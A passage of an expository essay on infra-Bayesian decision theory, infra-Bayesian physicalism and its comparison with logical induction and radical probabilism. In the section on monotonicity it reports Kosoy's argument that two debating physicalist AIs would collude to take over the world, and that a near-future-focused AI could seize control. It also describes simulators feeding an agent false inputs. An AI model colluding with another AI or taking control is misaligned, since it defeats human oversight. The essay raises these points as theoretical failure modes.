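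Any such theorem would need careful limits. An agent that plays transparent Newcomb many times could try each of the four policies for a while and find that two of them earn $1 million a round. Kosoy dismisses this as blind trial and error, but it works here. Kosoy later noted that an agent of the kind described in infra-Bayesian physicalism would one-box in repeated play. So her argument gives a good reason to expect this kind of agent to fail, but doesn't show that every learner must.

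### Does the trick only return what went in?

One critic objected in an online discussion with Kosoy that the Nirvana trick is circular. Whoever sets up the problem gives infinite reward to the cases they want the agent to ignore, so that maximin ignores them, but the critic argued that they could simply cross those cases out. The critic took the failure in transparent Newcomb as confirmation that the trick itself contributes nothing.

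The objection seems right about a single game. The agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because of the two Nirvana entries in the table, and maximin only removes them. An agent that assumed the best case instead of the worst would also one-box if wrong predictions brought an infinite penalty. Kosoy accepts this, but she prefers worst-case reasoning for the guarantees it provides.

Kosoy replied that Nirvana is no longer needed, since contradictory branches can lose their probability instead. She considers this a detail, and a critic could say that removing the probability is another way of crossing out the cases. Her main reply is that single games are the wrong test. Causal and evidential decision theorists assume that the agent already knows how the world works, in the form their theory requires. She would instead put a learning agent into a repeated game and see whether it converges to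 the best payoff.

According to Kosoy, a standard reinforcement learner passes this test in the original Newcomb's problem but not in predictor games in general. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, it observes that paying costs $100 and earns nothing that round. An infra-Bayesian learner with low regret provably converges to the best payoff in every pseudocausal game that its hypotheses cover.

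This reply answers part of the objection. The agent doesn't have to be told which game it is in, because the hypothesis about Omega is only one of many and the agent can learn to act on it. But someone still has to include a hypothesis that allows for a predictor and treats wrong predictions as contradictions. The critic was not persuaded, and said that a good learner should also solve problems like transparent Newcomb.

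## Infra-Bayesian physicalism

An agent that plays against a predictor may still be separate from its environment, exchanging only actions and observations with it. Real agents, however, are part of the physical world. They came into existence at some point, and other things can damage, copy or destroy them. Naturalized induction is the problem of how such an agent should form hypotheses about the world that contains it. In her interview with Filan, Kosoy credits the name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2021, she and Appel proposed a solution called infra-Bayesian physicalism.

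### Bridge rules

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, tries to predict its own inputs. Its hypotheses are programs that could have produced those inputs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. This weighting is meant to capture Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

Physicists apply Occam's razor to the laws of nature, but an agent can't use the equations of quantum field theory alone to predict what its camera will record. It also needs bridge rules, which specify where in the universe the agent is and how to translate quantum fields into pixels. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rules probably take longer to state than the laws of physics, so AIXI's prior penalises the true hypothesis for something unrelated to how simple the world is.

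A predictor that uses Solomonoff induction soon makes up for a penalty of a thousand bits, but Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent may not, because the time it takes to learn how to act can grow much faster than the length of the hypothesis. For example, an agent that earns a reward only by entering the right 20-bit password may need about a million attempts.

They also think that an agent like AIXI, which they call Cartesian because of its fixed boundary with the world, reasons strangely. If someone throws a towel over its camera, the agent takes fairly seriously the hypothesis that physics works normally until every pixel goes black, and that the constants of nature then change. It does so because this hypothesis is only slightly longer than the hypothesis that physics always works normally. In physical terms, though, the hypothesis is extremely complicated, because nothing in the laws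 of nature refers to this camera.

A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour the theory of evolution for explaining that existence.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a more exotic problem, in which intelligent beings in another universe simulate the agent and write its inputs somewhere easy to describe. If this makes the bridge rules 100 bits shorter, the agent will consider the simulation 2^100 times as likely as the real world, other things being equal. The simulators can then feed it a false prediction at a time they choose, and the agent may do something irreversible before it discovers the error. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to build an agent that reasons this way.

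A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the world from the outside, without giving the agent a special place in it. The agent then looks for its own program in that world.

### Beliefs about computations and physics

Given a finite list of programs that each output 0 or 1, a computational universe is an assignment of an output to every program on the list. With two programs, there are four computational universes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one is correct, but an agent that hasn't worked out what the programs output doesn't know which. Kosoy and Appel write Γ for the set of all computational universes.

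Some programs never finish, so they have no output. Kosoy assigns them a fictitious one, which does no harm because the agent will never get evidence about it.

The other ingredient is Φ, the set of possible states of the physical world, where a state can be a complete history. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one might describe the world in terms of tennis balls and people, and another in terms of quantum fields.

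A physicalist hypothesis, Θ, is an infra-Bayesian belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. In Gelb's terms, it is a supracontribution, a set of measures, each totaling at most 1, that the agent uses to find its worst expected loss. The belief has to be about pairs because physics and computation are connected. For example, if your computer is running a program, the number that will appear on its screen is the program's output, even if you don't know what it is.

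### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel use these connections to define what it means for the universe to run a program. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

To make this precise, infra-Bayesian physicalism adds a third variable, α, which is the set of computational universes consistent with everything the physical world reveals about computations. Suppose there are two programs, each of which outputs 0 or 1. If α is {10, 11}, the world reveals the first program's output and nothing about the second's, so it runs the first but not the second. If α is {00, 11}, the world reveals only that the two outputs match.

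The bridge transform turns Θ, a belief about pairs (y, x), into Br(Θ), a belief about triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ on these triples belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is in α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, if we replace each y by s(y), delete every triple in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α, the result is in Θ.

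The function s rewrites the results of computations. The second condition means that the original hypothesis must still allow the outcome however s changes the results, as long as the change is consistent with what the physical world reveals.

The smallest case has one program with a one-bit output, so Γ is {0, 1}. If the program runs, α is {0} or {1}, depending on its output. If it doesn't run, α is {0, 1}. We can compare two hypotheses that place no constraint on the output. Under the first, a screen shows the output, and under the second, the screen is always blank.

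To test whether a triple is possible, suppose the output is 0 and use the function s that changes it to 1.

| Hypothesis | Output, α, screen | After changing the output to 1 | Does Br(Θ) allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen shows output | 0, {0, 1}, "0" | Output 1 with "0" on the screen, which Θ excludes | no |
| Screen shows output | 0, {0}, "0" | Deleted, because 1 is not in {0} | yes |
| Screen is blank | 0, {0, 1}, blank | Output 1 with a blank screen, which Θ allows | yes |
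| Screen is blank | 0, {0}, blank | Deleted, because 1 is not in {0} | yes |

Deleting a triple leaves the contribution that gives everything zero weight, which is in every supracontribution. The other functions from Γ to Γ don't change the verdicts. So the program is certainly running if the screen shows the output, and may or may not be running if the screen is blank.

The transform also handles cases in between. Suppose the screen shows the correct output 90% of the time. It reads "0" with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.1 if the output is 1. These two distributions overlap by 0.1 on "0" and 0.1 on "1", for a total of 0.2. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability the program can have of not running. This makes sense because a screen that copies the output 80% of the time and otherwise shows a coin toss is also right 90% of the time.

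### Why a single distribution won't do

The transform gives useful answers only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about what programs output. If the screen is blank but the agent is certain that the output is 0, changing the output to 1 gives a result that Θ excludes. The transform then implies that the program is running, although nothing in the world depends on its output. Kosoy gives the example of asking whether the universe is running "2 + 2", to which the answer is always yes.

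A Bayesian with a credence of 1/2 in each output has nearly the same problem. If the program isn't running, the function s can move all the weight to an output of 1, and Θ allows that output a weight of at most 1/2. A contribution on which the program never runs therefore has a total of at most 1/2. With a thousand equally likely outputs, the limit would be 1/1,000. So for an agent whose hypothesis is a single distribution, more or less every program is always running.

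The agent's choices go wrong too, because its own decision procedure is one of the programs. To evaluate an option, the agent keeps only the contributions on which its program chooses that option, and finds the worst expected loss among them. Suppose pressing the left button leads to a loss of 0.5 and pressing the right button leads to the maximum loss of 1. If the agent's belief is a single distribution that gives 0.9 to pressing left and 0.1 to pressing right, the expected losses are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for left and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for right. The agent would press the right button, because the low probability it gave to that choice makes the expected loss small. With Knightian uncertainty about its own choice, both options can have a total weight of 1, so the agent compares 0.5 with 1 and presses left.

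This shows that the bridge transform needs sets of distributions, but a solution to naturalized induction with a different definition of "running a program" might not need them.

### How an agent finds itself

The agent's program, G, takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares how the world would be if G responded to a red room by raising the agent's left hand with how it would be if G raised the right hand instead. If the world would differ, the universe is running G with a red room as its input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. If nothing in the world depends on G's response, the agent has no reason to expect a red room.

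The agent's source code therefore replaces the bridge rules. For an agent that runs on a computer, this requires no extra information about the world, because a program can be written to have access to its own code. The agent can more or less ignore any hypothesis that describes a universe that never runs G, since the agent's choices would make no difference there.

Someone could also run G on a false history, such as one that records choices the agent would never make. If the agent had to take such runs into account, it could never trust its memory, and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore make the agent responsible for its response to a history only if the universe also ran G on every earlier part of that history and G chose the actions it records. An agent that wakes up from an anaesthetic meets this condition, because its history continues from where it stopped. A similar condition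 requires any computer the agent uses to have been giving correct answers. Kosoy and Appel regard this definition as tentative, and it makes the agent miss the best policy in some games with a predictor.

To choose a policy, the agent goes through four steps.

1. It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis.
2. It discards the physical states and averages the results, using its prior weights for the hypotheses.
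3. For each policy, it keeps the contributions on which G follows that policy wherever the agent is responsible for its response.
4. It picks the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose a light shows a program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another. The program is running in both cases. But in an even mixture of the two hypotheses, the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the output is, so the transform would not detect the program.

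Kosoy and Appel check their theory against cases where there really is a boundary between the agent and its environment. They prove that if the environment responds only to what the agent actually does, a physicalist agent evaluates each policy exactly as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent would. Their evaluations can differ if the environment simulates the agent, because a selfish physicalist counts what happens in the simulation as happening to itself. Kosoy and Appel didn't prove any regret bounds for physicalist agents.

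### What a physicalist can care about

A Cartesian agent's losses depend only on its actions and observations, but people care about things they never see, and they still care about them when their picture of the world changes. Suppose an agent wants many paperclips to exist, and then learns that the world consists of quantum fields. If its goal referred to objects in its old picture of the world, it would need another bridge rule to find paperclips among the fields.

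Kosoy and Appel avoid this by making the loss a function of y and α, so it depends on what computations would output and which of them the universe runs. These variables stay the same when the agent changes its theory of physics. To want paperclips, a physicalist agent picks a theory of physics in which it can define them, and wants the universe to run simulations of worlds with many paperclips.

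This commits the agent to computationalism, the view that a thing and a simulation of it are equally real. Kosoy told Filan that the agent can't distinguish a quantum world that simulates a classical one from a classical world that simulates a quantum one. Some people find this liberating, since the agent never has to worry about whether it is living in a simulation. Matolcsi finds it uncomfortable, because a physicalist agent would be satisfied if the moments of someone's life were simulated on different computers, a thousand years apart, and to some extent even in the wrong order.

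It is also unclear whether there is an objective fact about which programs are running. If the agent knows the result of a computation, the transform treats that result as something the physical world reveals, as with "2 + 2". What exists then seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel tentatively answer that the agent is a physical object, so once it has learned a result, the physical world does contain a record of it.

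### Copies of the agent

A selfish agent cares only about what happens to itself. Let L(d) be its loss from a complete life d. If the universe runs the agent's program through several histories, the physicalist loss is

min over histories h that the agent experiences of max { L(d) : d is a complete life that begins with h }.

Suppose a complete life lasts two days, and each bad day adds 0.5 to the loss. One copy of the agent has a good day and is then destroyed. Its missing second day is counted as a bad one, the worst case, so its loss is 0.5. Another copy has two bad days, for a loss of 1. The agent's overall loss is 0.5, because the best-off copy determines it. If the universe also ran a copy that had two good days, the overall loss would be 0.

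Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary, but in any version of the theory the number of copies with the same history makes no difference. This is because the transform shows only whether the universe runs G on a given history, not how many times. Philosophers disagree about whether you should think you are ten times as likely to be in a universe with ten people exactly like you as in a universe with one. A physicalist agent gives the universe with ten no extra weight.

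Kosoy supports this with cases about computers. If two servers in different rooms run the same AI, there seem to be two copies of it, and perhaps there still are if the servers stand side by side. But one computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, or just have thicker wires, and it is hard to say at what point there is only one copy. She concludes that the number of copies isn't well defined.

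A universe can still run an agent through different histories. If it runs G on both a red room and a green room, it contains two copies of the agent in the relevant sense. If nearly everything happens to some copy under a hypothesis, the agent's losses are much the same whatever it does, so that hypothesis usually has little influence on its choices.

Kosoy has also considered agents that do count copies, in an example about robots. Pressing button C takes a robot to room 0 or room 1 with equal probability. Pressing A duplicates any robot in room 0, and pressing B duplicates any robot in room 1. If every robot alternates between C and A, two-thirds of the robots' memories of pressing C will be of arriving in room 0, compared with one-third if they alternate between C and B. So the probability a typical robot should give to room 0 depends on what the robots do afterwards. No ordinary environment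 behaves like this, but an infra-Bayesian can treat it like an environment that predicts the agent's policy.

### The monotonicity principle

The theory's most controversial feature follows from the blank screen example, where the transform could show that a program was certainly running but not that it wasn't.

Suppose one agent has a loss of 0 if the program runs and 1 if it doesn't, and another agent has the opposite losses. Their worst-case losses are as follows.

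| | Screen shows the output | Screen is blank |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the program to run | 0 | 1 |
| Wants the program not to run | 1 | 1 |

The first agent prefers the screen that shows the output. The second gets no benefit from the blank screen, because it assumes the worst, which is that the program is still running somewhere. Nothing it does can reduce its loss, so it behaves as if it didn't care.

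Kosoy and Appel prove in general that whenever Br(Θ) contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution made by moving weight from a set α to a smaller set that still contains y. A smaller α means the physical world reveals more about computations. An agent that assumes the worst therefore acts as if its loss at α were the highest loss at any such smaller set. It follows that running more computations can never increase the loss, which is called the monotonicity principle.

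The reason is that any description of the world may leave out details. A description in terms of quantum fields might omit finer structure that could be running programs the description doesn't mention. Learning more about that structure should only make the agent more certain about which programs are running. Kosoy and Appel can't keep this property and also let an agent be sure that a program is not running.

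The principle conflicts with what most people want. Under it, the worst possible outcome for a selfish physicalist is always death, and for an unselfish one it is the destruction of everything that matters. Adding a world unconnected to ours can never make things worse, even if everyone in it is in agony. Yet people can easily imagine lives and worlds they consider worse than nothing.

The agent can still prefer good lives to bad ones. It might consider running a happy person's program a great improvement to the universe, and running a suffering person's program no improvement. Kosoy has argued that if the accessible universe is finite, such an agent would have a reason not to create a hell, because it could use the same space for a heaven. Matolcsi doesn't trust this argument. An agent that could get an ice cream by creating a hell would gain the ice cream and lose nothing. It might also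 build a torture chamber because it values the experience of rescuing someone from one. He would rather have an AI that kills everyone to make paperclips than one that can't conceive of anything worse than non-existence.

Kosoy has pointed out that several AI safety proposals would be much less safe if the AI were a physicalist. In one, two AIs debate, and a win for either is a loss for the other. But if a loss function and its negative both obey the monotonicity principle, running more computations can never change either, so the two AIs can't have opposed interests in which computations run. Kosoy expects that they would cooperate to take over the world, then run both their programs on the input "I won the debate". Another proposal is to make an AI care mainly about the near future. This fails because a physicalist agent's loss depends on which programs run, not on when they run. The agent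 would care mainly about running its program on short histories, and it could take over the world before doing so.

### Four responses

Kosoy and Appel suggested four responses to the conflict with human preferences, roughly in order of plausibility.

The first is that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since our evolution didn't require it. It took people centuries to stop thinking of their minds as separate from nature. We would then need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe. Kosoy later sketched an AI that treats its user as a privileged observer and itself as an ordinary part of the world. Its loss depends on the user's actions and observations, so it doesn't have to obey the monotonicity principle. But it needs bridge rules to locate the user, so it can come to believe that the user is in a simulation. Kosoy doesn't consider this a failure of alignment, because the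 user would find the same hypothesis convincing.

The second is that something is wrong with the theory. One could change the transform so that it assumes the universe runs as few programs as possible. That would allow any preferences, but a more detailed description of the world could then contradict a less detailed one. Kosoy and Appel expect this to interfere with learning.

The third is that nobody can be certain what death is like, because no agent has died before. An open-minded agent will give some probability to an afterlife, so death won't seem as bad as the worst possible outcome. People who would rather die than suffer might then actually have a prior that favours survival in some form. This seems strained, because such people say they would prefer not to exist, and many are sure that death is the end.

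The last option is to accept the principle and its consequences. One reader of the theory offered some support for this, suggesting that evolution gave us an intense aversion to certain kinds of suffering because they usually threatened our survival, and that a preference for non-existence is a side effect. But that origin would not show that the preference is mistaken.

### Does the theory mix belief with value?

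One critic thinks the theory fails because it combines an account of what an agent can know and do with an account of what the agent should value. The critic thinks the theory might work if it dealt only with the first.

The objection identifies a real problem. The claim that nobody can rule out hidden computations is reasonable, but it is a claim about belief. It restricts preferences only because the agent evaluates everything by the worst case. A Bayesian who thought there was a 5% chance that hidden structure contains suffering people could still try to reduce the suffering she knows about, because that suffering would add to her expected loss. But the theory's account of belief is hard to separate from its worst-case rule. The transform requires Knightian uncertainty, and the agent needs some rule for making decisions under it. Of the rules Kosoy has considered, only maximin and a few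 others allow an agent to learn.

Matolcsi considers physicalism the most interesting part of Kosoy's research, but he regards it as basically a failed framework because of monotonicity. He notes that Kosoy was already thinking in infra-Bayesian terms when she developed it, and he sees no strong reason why a theory of Occam's razor should need infra-Bayesianism.

Matolcsi also doubts how well the theory captures Occam's razor. Removing the bridge rules shortens the true hypothesis, but the agent then needs beliefs about the outputs of programs and how they relate to physics, which take many bits to describe. Kosoy replies that any agent needs beliefs about computations, so this is no disadvantage compared with AIXI. Matolcsi adds that the mathematics is so complicated that he struggled to work out even the simplest examples.

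### Kosoy's assessment and later work

About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy wrote that she had found no new problems with it but had made little progress on its open questions. She considered monotonicity the strongest objection, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. Physicalism was still her best guess about naturalized induction. She also conjectured that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually reason this way.

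One open question was how to apply the theory to quantum mechanics, where an experimenter can't measure certain pairs of quantities, such as position and momentum, at the same time. Kosoy gave Filan a preliminary answer. In it, every measurable quantity has a definite value, and the probabilities for each quantity are the usual quantum ones. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how the values of different quantities are correlated. Because of monotonicity, the worst case is the one where the universe runs as few computations as it can, and Kosoy believes this reproduces the normal predictions without requiring many worlds. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops the idea with examples and theorems, but describes the underlying framework as still somewhat tentative.

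*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) calls the monotonicity requirement the biggest limitation of the earlier theory and gives new definitions that remove it. If the new definitions work, they answer the main objection. But Kosoy's account of quantum mechanics used monotonicity to explain why the universe runs as few computations as possible, so a theory without monotonicity would need another explanation.

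## How the two approaches differ and whether they can be combined

An infra-Bayesian physicalist agent and a logical inductor are both unsure what programs will output. The logical inductor assigns a single probability to each possible output, while the physicalist agent leaves these probabilities unspecified. The two approaches differ in the same way when they handle ordinary data.

### One stream, four reasoners

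Suppose every even-numbered bit in an endless stream is 0. The odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex for anyone to model, and nine in ten of them are 1s, in an order that looks random.

A Bayesian starts with equal credence in two hypotheses about a sequence of bits. Under the first, the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are tosses of a fair coin. Under the second, each even bit is 0 with probability 0.8 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. In the actual sequence, every even bit is 0 and nine in ten odd bits are 1. The second hypothesis gives the first 20 bits about 4.3 times the probability that the first does, and after 200 bits the odds in its favour are about two million to one. The Bayesian therefore gives the next even bit about a 20% chance of being 1, although the first hypothesis was exactly right about the even bits. This happens because Bayesian updating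 weighs each hypothesis by its predictions of all the bits together, and the first hypothesis predicts the odd bits badly.

Adding a hypothesis that combines the good half of each would solve this case, but someone has to think of that hypothesis first. The Bayesian's only guarantee is that its probability for the whole stream is at least half of what either hypothesis gives.

Jeffrey's agent might begin with the same credences. But she can notice from the record that no even bit has ever been 1 and raise her credence that the next one will be 0 from 0.8 to 0.99, even if she had no such hypothesis before. Radical probabilists allow this fluid update but don't require it. If she stays at 0.8, a bookie can pay her 80 cents before each even bit for a ticket worth $1 if the bit is 0, and he makes 20 cents each time. Whether that counts against her depends on whether we consider bookies who risk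 money.

Suppose that a logical inductor receives the bits as they arrive, as well as the theorems that Garrabrant and colleagues' version receives. It has to learn the pattern. One of its traders buys a share in "the next even bit is 0" each time and ignores the odd bits. This trader would exploit the market if the price stayed at $0.80, so the price approaches $1. The price of a share in "the next odd bit is 1" approaches $0.90, as long as no efficient trader can exploit a pattern in the odd bits.

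An infra-Bayesian that is sure of the partial hypothesis that every even bit is 0 will pay up to $1 for a ticket on the next even bit being 0, but nothing for a ticket on an odd bit.

| | Next even bit is 0 | Next odd bit is 1 | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with the two hypotheses | credence stays near 0.8 | credence near 0.9 | a total score close to that of the better hypothesis |
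| Jeffrey's agent | any coherent credence | any coherent credence | no sure loss |
| Logical inductor | price approaches $1 | price approaches $0.90 | no efficient trader makes unlimited profits at limited risk |
| Infra-Bayesian sure of the partial hypothesis | pays up to $1 | pays nothing | the best worst-case result that the hypothesis allows |

The infra-Bayesian's caution can make it miss good bets. If someone sold 50-cent tickets on each odd bit being 1, the inductor would value them at 90 cents, but the infra-Bayesian would refuse them unless it also had a hypothesis that limited how often the odd bits could be 0.

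### When two partial hypotheses are both true

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski describes infra-Bayesian learning as a "one-winner" system, in which only the most useful partial hypothesis ends up with probability 1. A logical inductor, by contrast, learns every partial pattern that an efficient trader can bet on.

For example, suppose bits 5, 15, 25 and so on are always 1, and an infra-Bayesian gives this second hypothesis half of the prior weight. A ticket pays $1 if bit 15 is 1 and bit 16 is 0. Under the first hypothesis, bit 15 could be 0, so the ticket's worst-case value is zero. Under the second, bit 16 could be 1, so the worst-case value is again zero. The agent will pay nothing for the ticket, even though it is certain to win if both hypotheses are true. In a logical inductor, traders push up the price of each part, and the price of the combined ticket approaches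 $1 too.

An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this by including the conjunction of the two hypotheses as a third hypothesis. But ten compatible patterns have 1,023 combinations, and the agent has to divide its prior among them.

The inductor's advantage is in its beliefs, and Demski asks how far that advantage carries over to decisions. He thinks an inductor-based agent should be able to learn to randomise at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict everything except the agent's random numbers. He sketches, but doesn't complete, a proof in which one trader bets that no other option beats randomising in the long run.

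### A market for partial hypotheses

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) had already combined partial hypotheses with logical induction in a theory of prediction. It adapts logical induction's market to observations that may be random. An incomplete model, an early form of partial hypothesis, is a convex set M of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations.

Her main theorem says that for any countable list of such models, there is a forecaster with the following property. If the true process is μ, then for every M on the list that contains μ,

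distance(Fₙ, Mₙ) → 0 as n grows, with probability 1 under μ.

Fₙ is the forecast after n observations, and Mₙ is roughly M with each member conditioned on those observations. If several models contain μ, the forecast converges to all of them. The theorem holds even if an adversary picks μ from M and makes it depend on the forecasts.

The distance is the largest disagreement about the expected value of any bet whose payoff doesn't depend too sharply on the distant future. Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem gives a stronger kind of convergence because it covers every future event, but it requires a complete hypothesis.

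In the proof, each model has its own gamblers. Suppose the forecast probability that the next even bit is 0 is 0.8, while every distribution in M puts it at 1. A ticket that pays out if the bit is 0 is then worth more under every distribution in M than under the forecast. A standard theorem about convex sets guarantees that some bet like this exists whenever the forecast is outside M. The gamblers bet only when their expected gain is at least a fixed fraction of what they risk, and they wait until their earlier bets are nearly settled. If the forecast stayed away from M, their winnings would grow without limit. But a fixed-point theorem provides forecasts at which all the gamblers together never make a profit, so these forecasts can't stay away from M.

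The models can be quite varied. For example, one might give each of three possible observations a probability of at least 0.1, which fits any process observed through a sensor that outputs a random reading 30% of the time.

Kosoy's forecaster combines features of both approaches. Its hypotheses are partial, but its forecast is always a single distribution, which also covers the odd-numbered bits. Each forecast must agree with the observations so far but need not be the previous forecast conditioned on the latest observation. Changes in belief can therefore be non-rigid, as radical probabilists allow.

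The theorem does not cover action, because the forecaster only observes. It gives no rate of learning, and Kosoy sets aside how much computation the forecaster needs.

Infra-Bayesianism grew out of an attempt to deal with action. Appel had planned a short summary of Kosoy's posts on incomplete models, but the two could find no good update rule for a set of environments, so they turned to measures paired with constants. This let the agent act consistently, but unlike the forecaster, it had to follow a fixed rule.

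### A Bayesian that can refer to its own predictions

A Bayesian can also learn partial patterns with the right hypothesis class. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved this for a normalised version of Solomonoff induction. They also showed that the ordinary version can fail to learn that each even bit repeats the one before. When they used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits, it gave the correct bit a probability well below 1 at infinitely many even positions.

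*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses hypotheses that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the same oracle. When the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions. With this device, the predictor's hypothesis class includes the predictor itself and hypotheses that copy some of its forecasts.

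For the stream with 0s at the even positions, one such hypothesis assigns probability 1 to every even bit being 0 and copies the predictor's probabilities for the odd bits. It always does as well as the predictor on the odd bits, so it can't lose to a rival that describes them better than the predictor does. Each time the predictor assigns probability 0.8 to an even bit being 0, the hypothesis's success relative to the predictor grows by a factor of 1.25. If the hypothesis has a prior credence of 0.01, it can never be more than 100 times as successful as the predictor, so this can happen at most 20 times.

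Kusum's theorem covers any model that sets a computable lower and upper limit on the probability of the next bit. Let dₜ be how far the predictor's forecast at time t falls outside the limits. If the true process respects them, then

2 × E[d₁² + d₂² + …] ≤ (K + C) × ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the limits and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

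Kusum's models are less varied than Kosoy's, but Kusum bounds how much error to expect, which Kosoy does not. The bound also covers patterns that hold only with a fixed probability. Matolcsi had reported that case as open, and Kusum settles it only for the version with an oracle.

So the Bayesian failed on the stream because of its hypotheses, not because it conditionalized. But the remedy is far from practical. A program can get closer and closer to a suitable oracle's answers, but it can't tell how close it is. The predictor also doesn't choose actions.

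### Sets of probabilities and uncertain evidence

Jeffrey's 1983 essay "Bayesianism with a Human Face" allows a set of probability functions to represent an incomplete state of judgement, so a person need not always have exact credences. If someone judges only that rain is more likely than not, for example, the set contains every function that gives rain a probability above 0.5. A radical probabilist can therefore accept sets of distributions, though these sets don't come with a rule for making choices.

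The simplest way to combine such a set with Jeffrey conditioning is to update each member separately. In the candlelight example, the observer ended with credences of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 in green, blue and violet. Suppose that her credence that the cloth is her sister's, given that it is blue, can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of exactly 0.5. Her overall credence that it is her sister's then ranges from 0.37 to 0.55 before the update and from 0.685 to 0.835 after it.

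Like conditioning each member separately, this can make an agent abandon its plan. But we can extend the infra-Bayesian rule to uncertain evidence. Let L(x) be the probability of getting a certain signal in outcome x, and let g be the rewards the agent would have received without the signal. The raw update becomes

(θ, b) → (L × θ, b + E_θ[(1 − L) × g]).

If L is 1 for outcomes in O and 0 elsewhere, this is the original rule.

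Suppose that in the coin game where saying "heads" after heads pays 0.2 in REVERSE HEADS, the agent now only glimpses the coin and sees the correct side 90% of the time. The coin looks like heads, and the agent would have said "tails" if it had looked like tails.

| | Measure on heads | Measure on tails | Constant | Value of saying "heads" | Value of saying "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
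| REVERSE HEADS | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | | | | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The agent says "tails", as its best plan requires. If it had updated each environment separately, the worst cases would have been 0.23 for "heads" and 0.10 for "tails", so it would have said "heads" and broken the plan.

With virtual evidence, an agent needed only the ratio of the two likelihoods, here 9 to 1, but the infra-Bayesian update requires the likelihoods themselves because they determine how much reward the other branch contributes. The signal must also be one the agent could have anticipated. Uncertain evidence is therefore fairly easy to combine with infra-Bayesianism, but a fluid update has no likelihood function L to put into the formula.

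### Turing reinforcement learning

Demski thinks radical probabilism and infra-Bayesianism are plausibly "two orthogonal dimensions of generalization for rationality", and that we should eventually generalise in both directions. In the discussion of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Kosoy agreed, but she thought her framework could already accommodate radical probabilism through what she calls Turing reinforcement learning.

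In this version of reinforcement learning, the agent can run any program on a computer. It chooses its actions and which programs to run, then observes the world and the programs' outputs. Its hypotheses can connect events in the world to these outputs, for instance by identifying a physical event with the output of a program.

Suppose that the odd-numbered bits in a stream are the outputs of a short program that takes a day to compute each one, while the bits arrive every hour. A very long program computes the same outputs but takes only a second for each. Long programs have low prior weight, so an agent would need a huge amount of data to learn from the stream alone that the long program predicts the bits. But it can learn from the stream that the short program fits, use its spare time to gather evidence that the two programs agree, and then use the fast one to predict the next bit. Its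 credence in that bit may change sharply without any new observation of the stream. Kosoy hoped to prove that such an agent learns well from both kinds of evidence, but she had not worked out the details.

Demski replied that this addresses logical uncertainty, one of the main reasons for interest in radical probabilism, but not radical probabilism itself, because the agent must still follow the infra-Bayesian update rule. Kosoy answered that a radical update is equivalent to an update on hidden evidence. Here the hidden evidence is mathematical, and the agent's beliefs about the physical world, considered alone, change radically.

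Demski accepted that description but didn't want to have to specify the hidden evidence. Someone may sleep on a problem and wake up with a different, firmer view, without being able to name anything she has learned. He preferred to characterise all rational changes of mind together, as the logical induction criterion does. Kosoy doubted that exploitability was the right test.

Demski also asked whether Kosoy's kind of agent could imitate any reasoner that combined the two approaches. One of the agent's hypotheses might be that the outputs of some program X can be trusted. Kosoy was fairly sure this would work, although an agent that relied only on such opaque hypotheses would need a lot of data and computation. She suggested using programs like X as parts of more transparent hypotheses.

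Even if Kosoy is right, this doesn't give us the combined theory. The agent's beliefs will be as good as X's, but we still need an account of how X should revise its beliefs. Her proposal is more convincing for an agent whose designer knows which computations will be useful.

They also disagreed about human values. Demski thinks an AI trying to learn what people want should treat them as radical probabilists, because people often change their preferences on reflection and endorse the change. Kosoy finds it fairly easy to imagine that she has a fixed utility function, apart from some inconsistency in how she discounts the future. She suggested that philosophical deliberation about values might be partly a show for other people. She would accept a broader theory if it kept all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and allowed more kinds of goals. Demski agreed that logical induction isn't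 that theory, but he suspects there is one that contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism.

### Prices with a gap

Demski suggested that such a theory could use a market with a gap between buying and selling prices. He saw radical probabilism as a changing market in beliefs and thought infra-Bayesianism was close to the idea that each belief can have two prices. In the stream, the agent might buy and sell tickets on an even bit being 0 at close to $1, but buy tickets on an odd bit being 1 only below 85 cents and sell them only above 95 cents. Demski wasn't sure what formalism would unify the two approaches.

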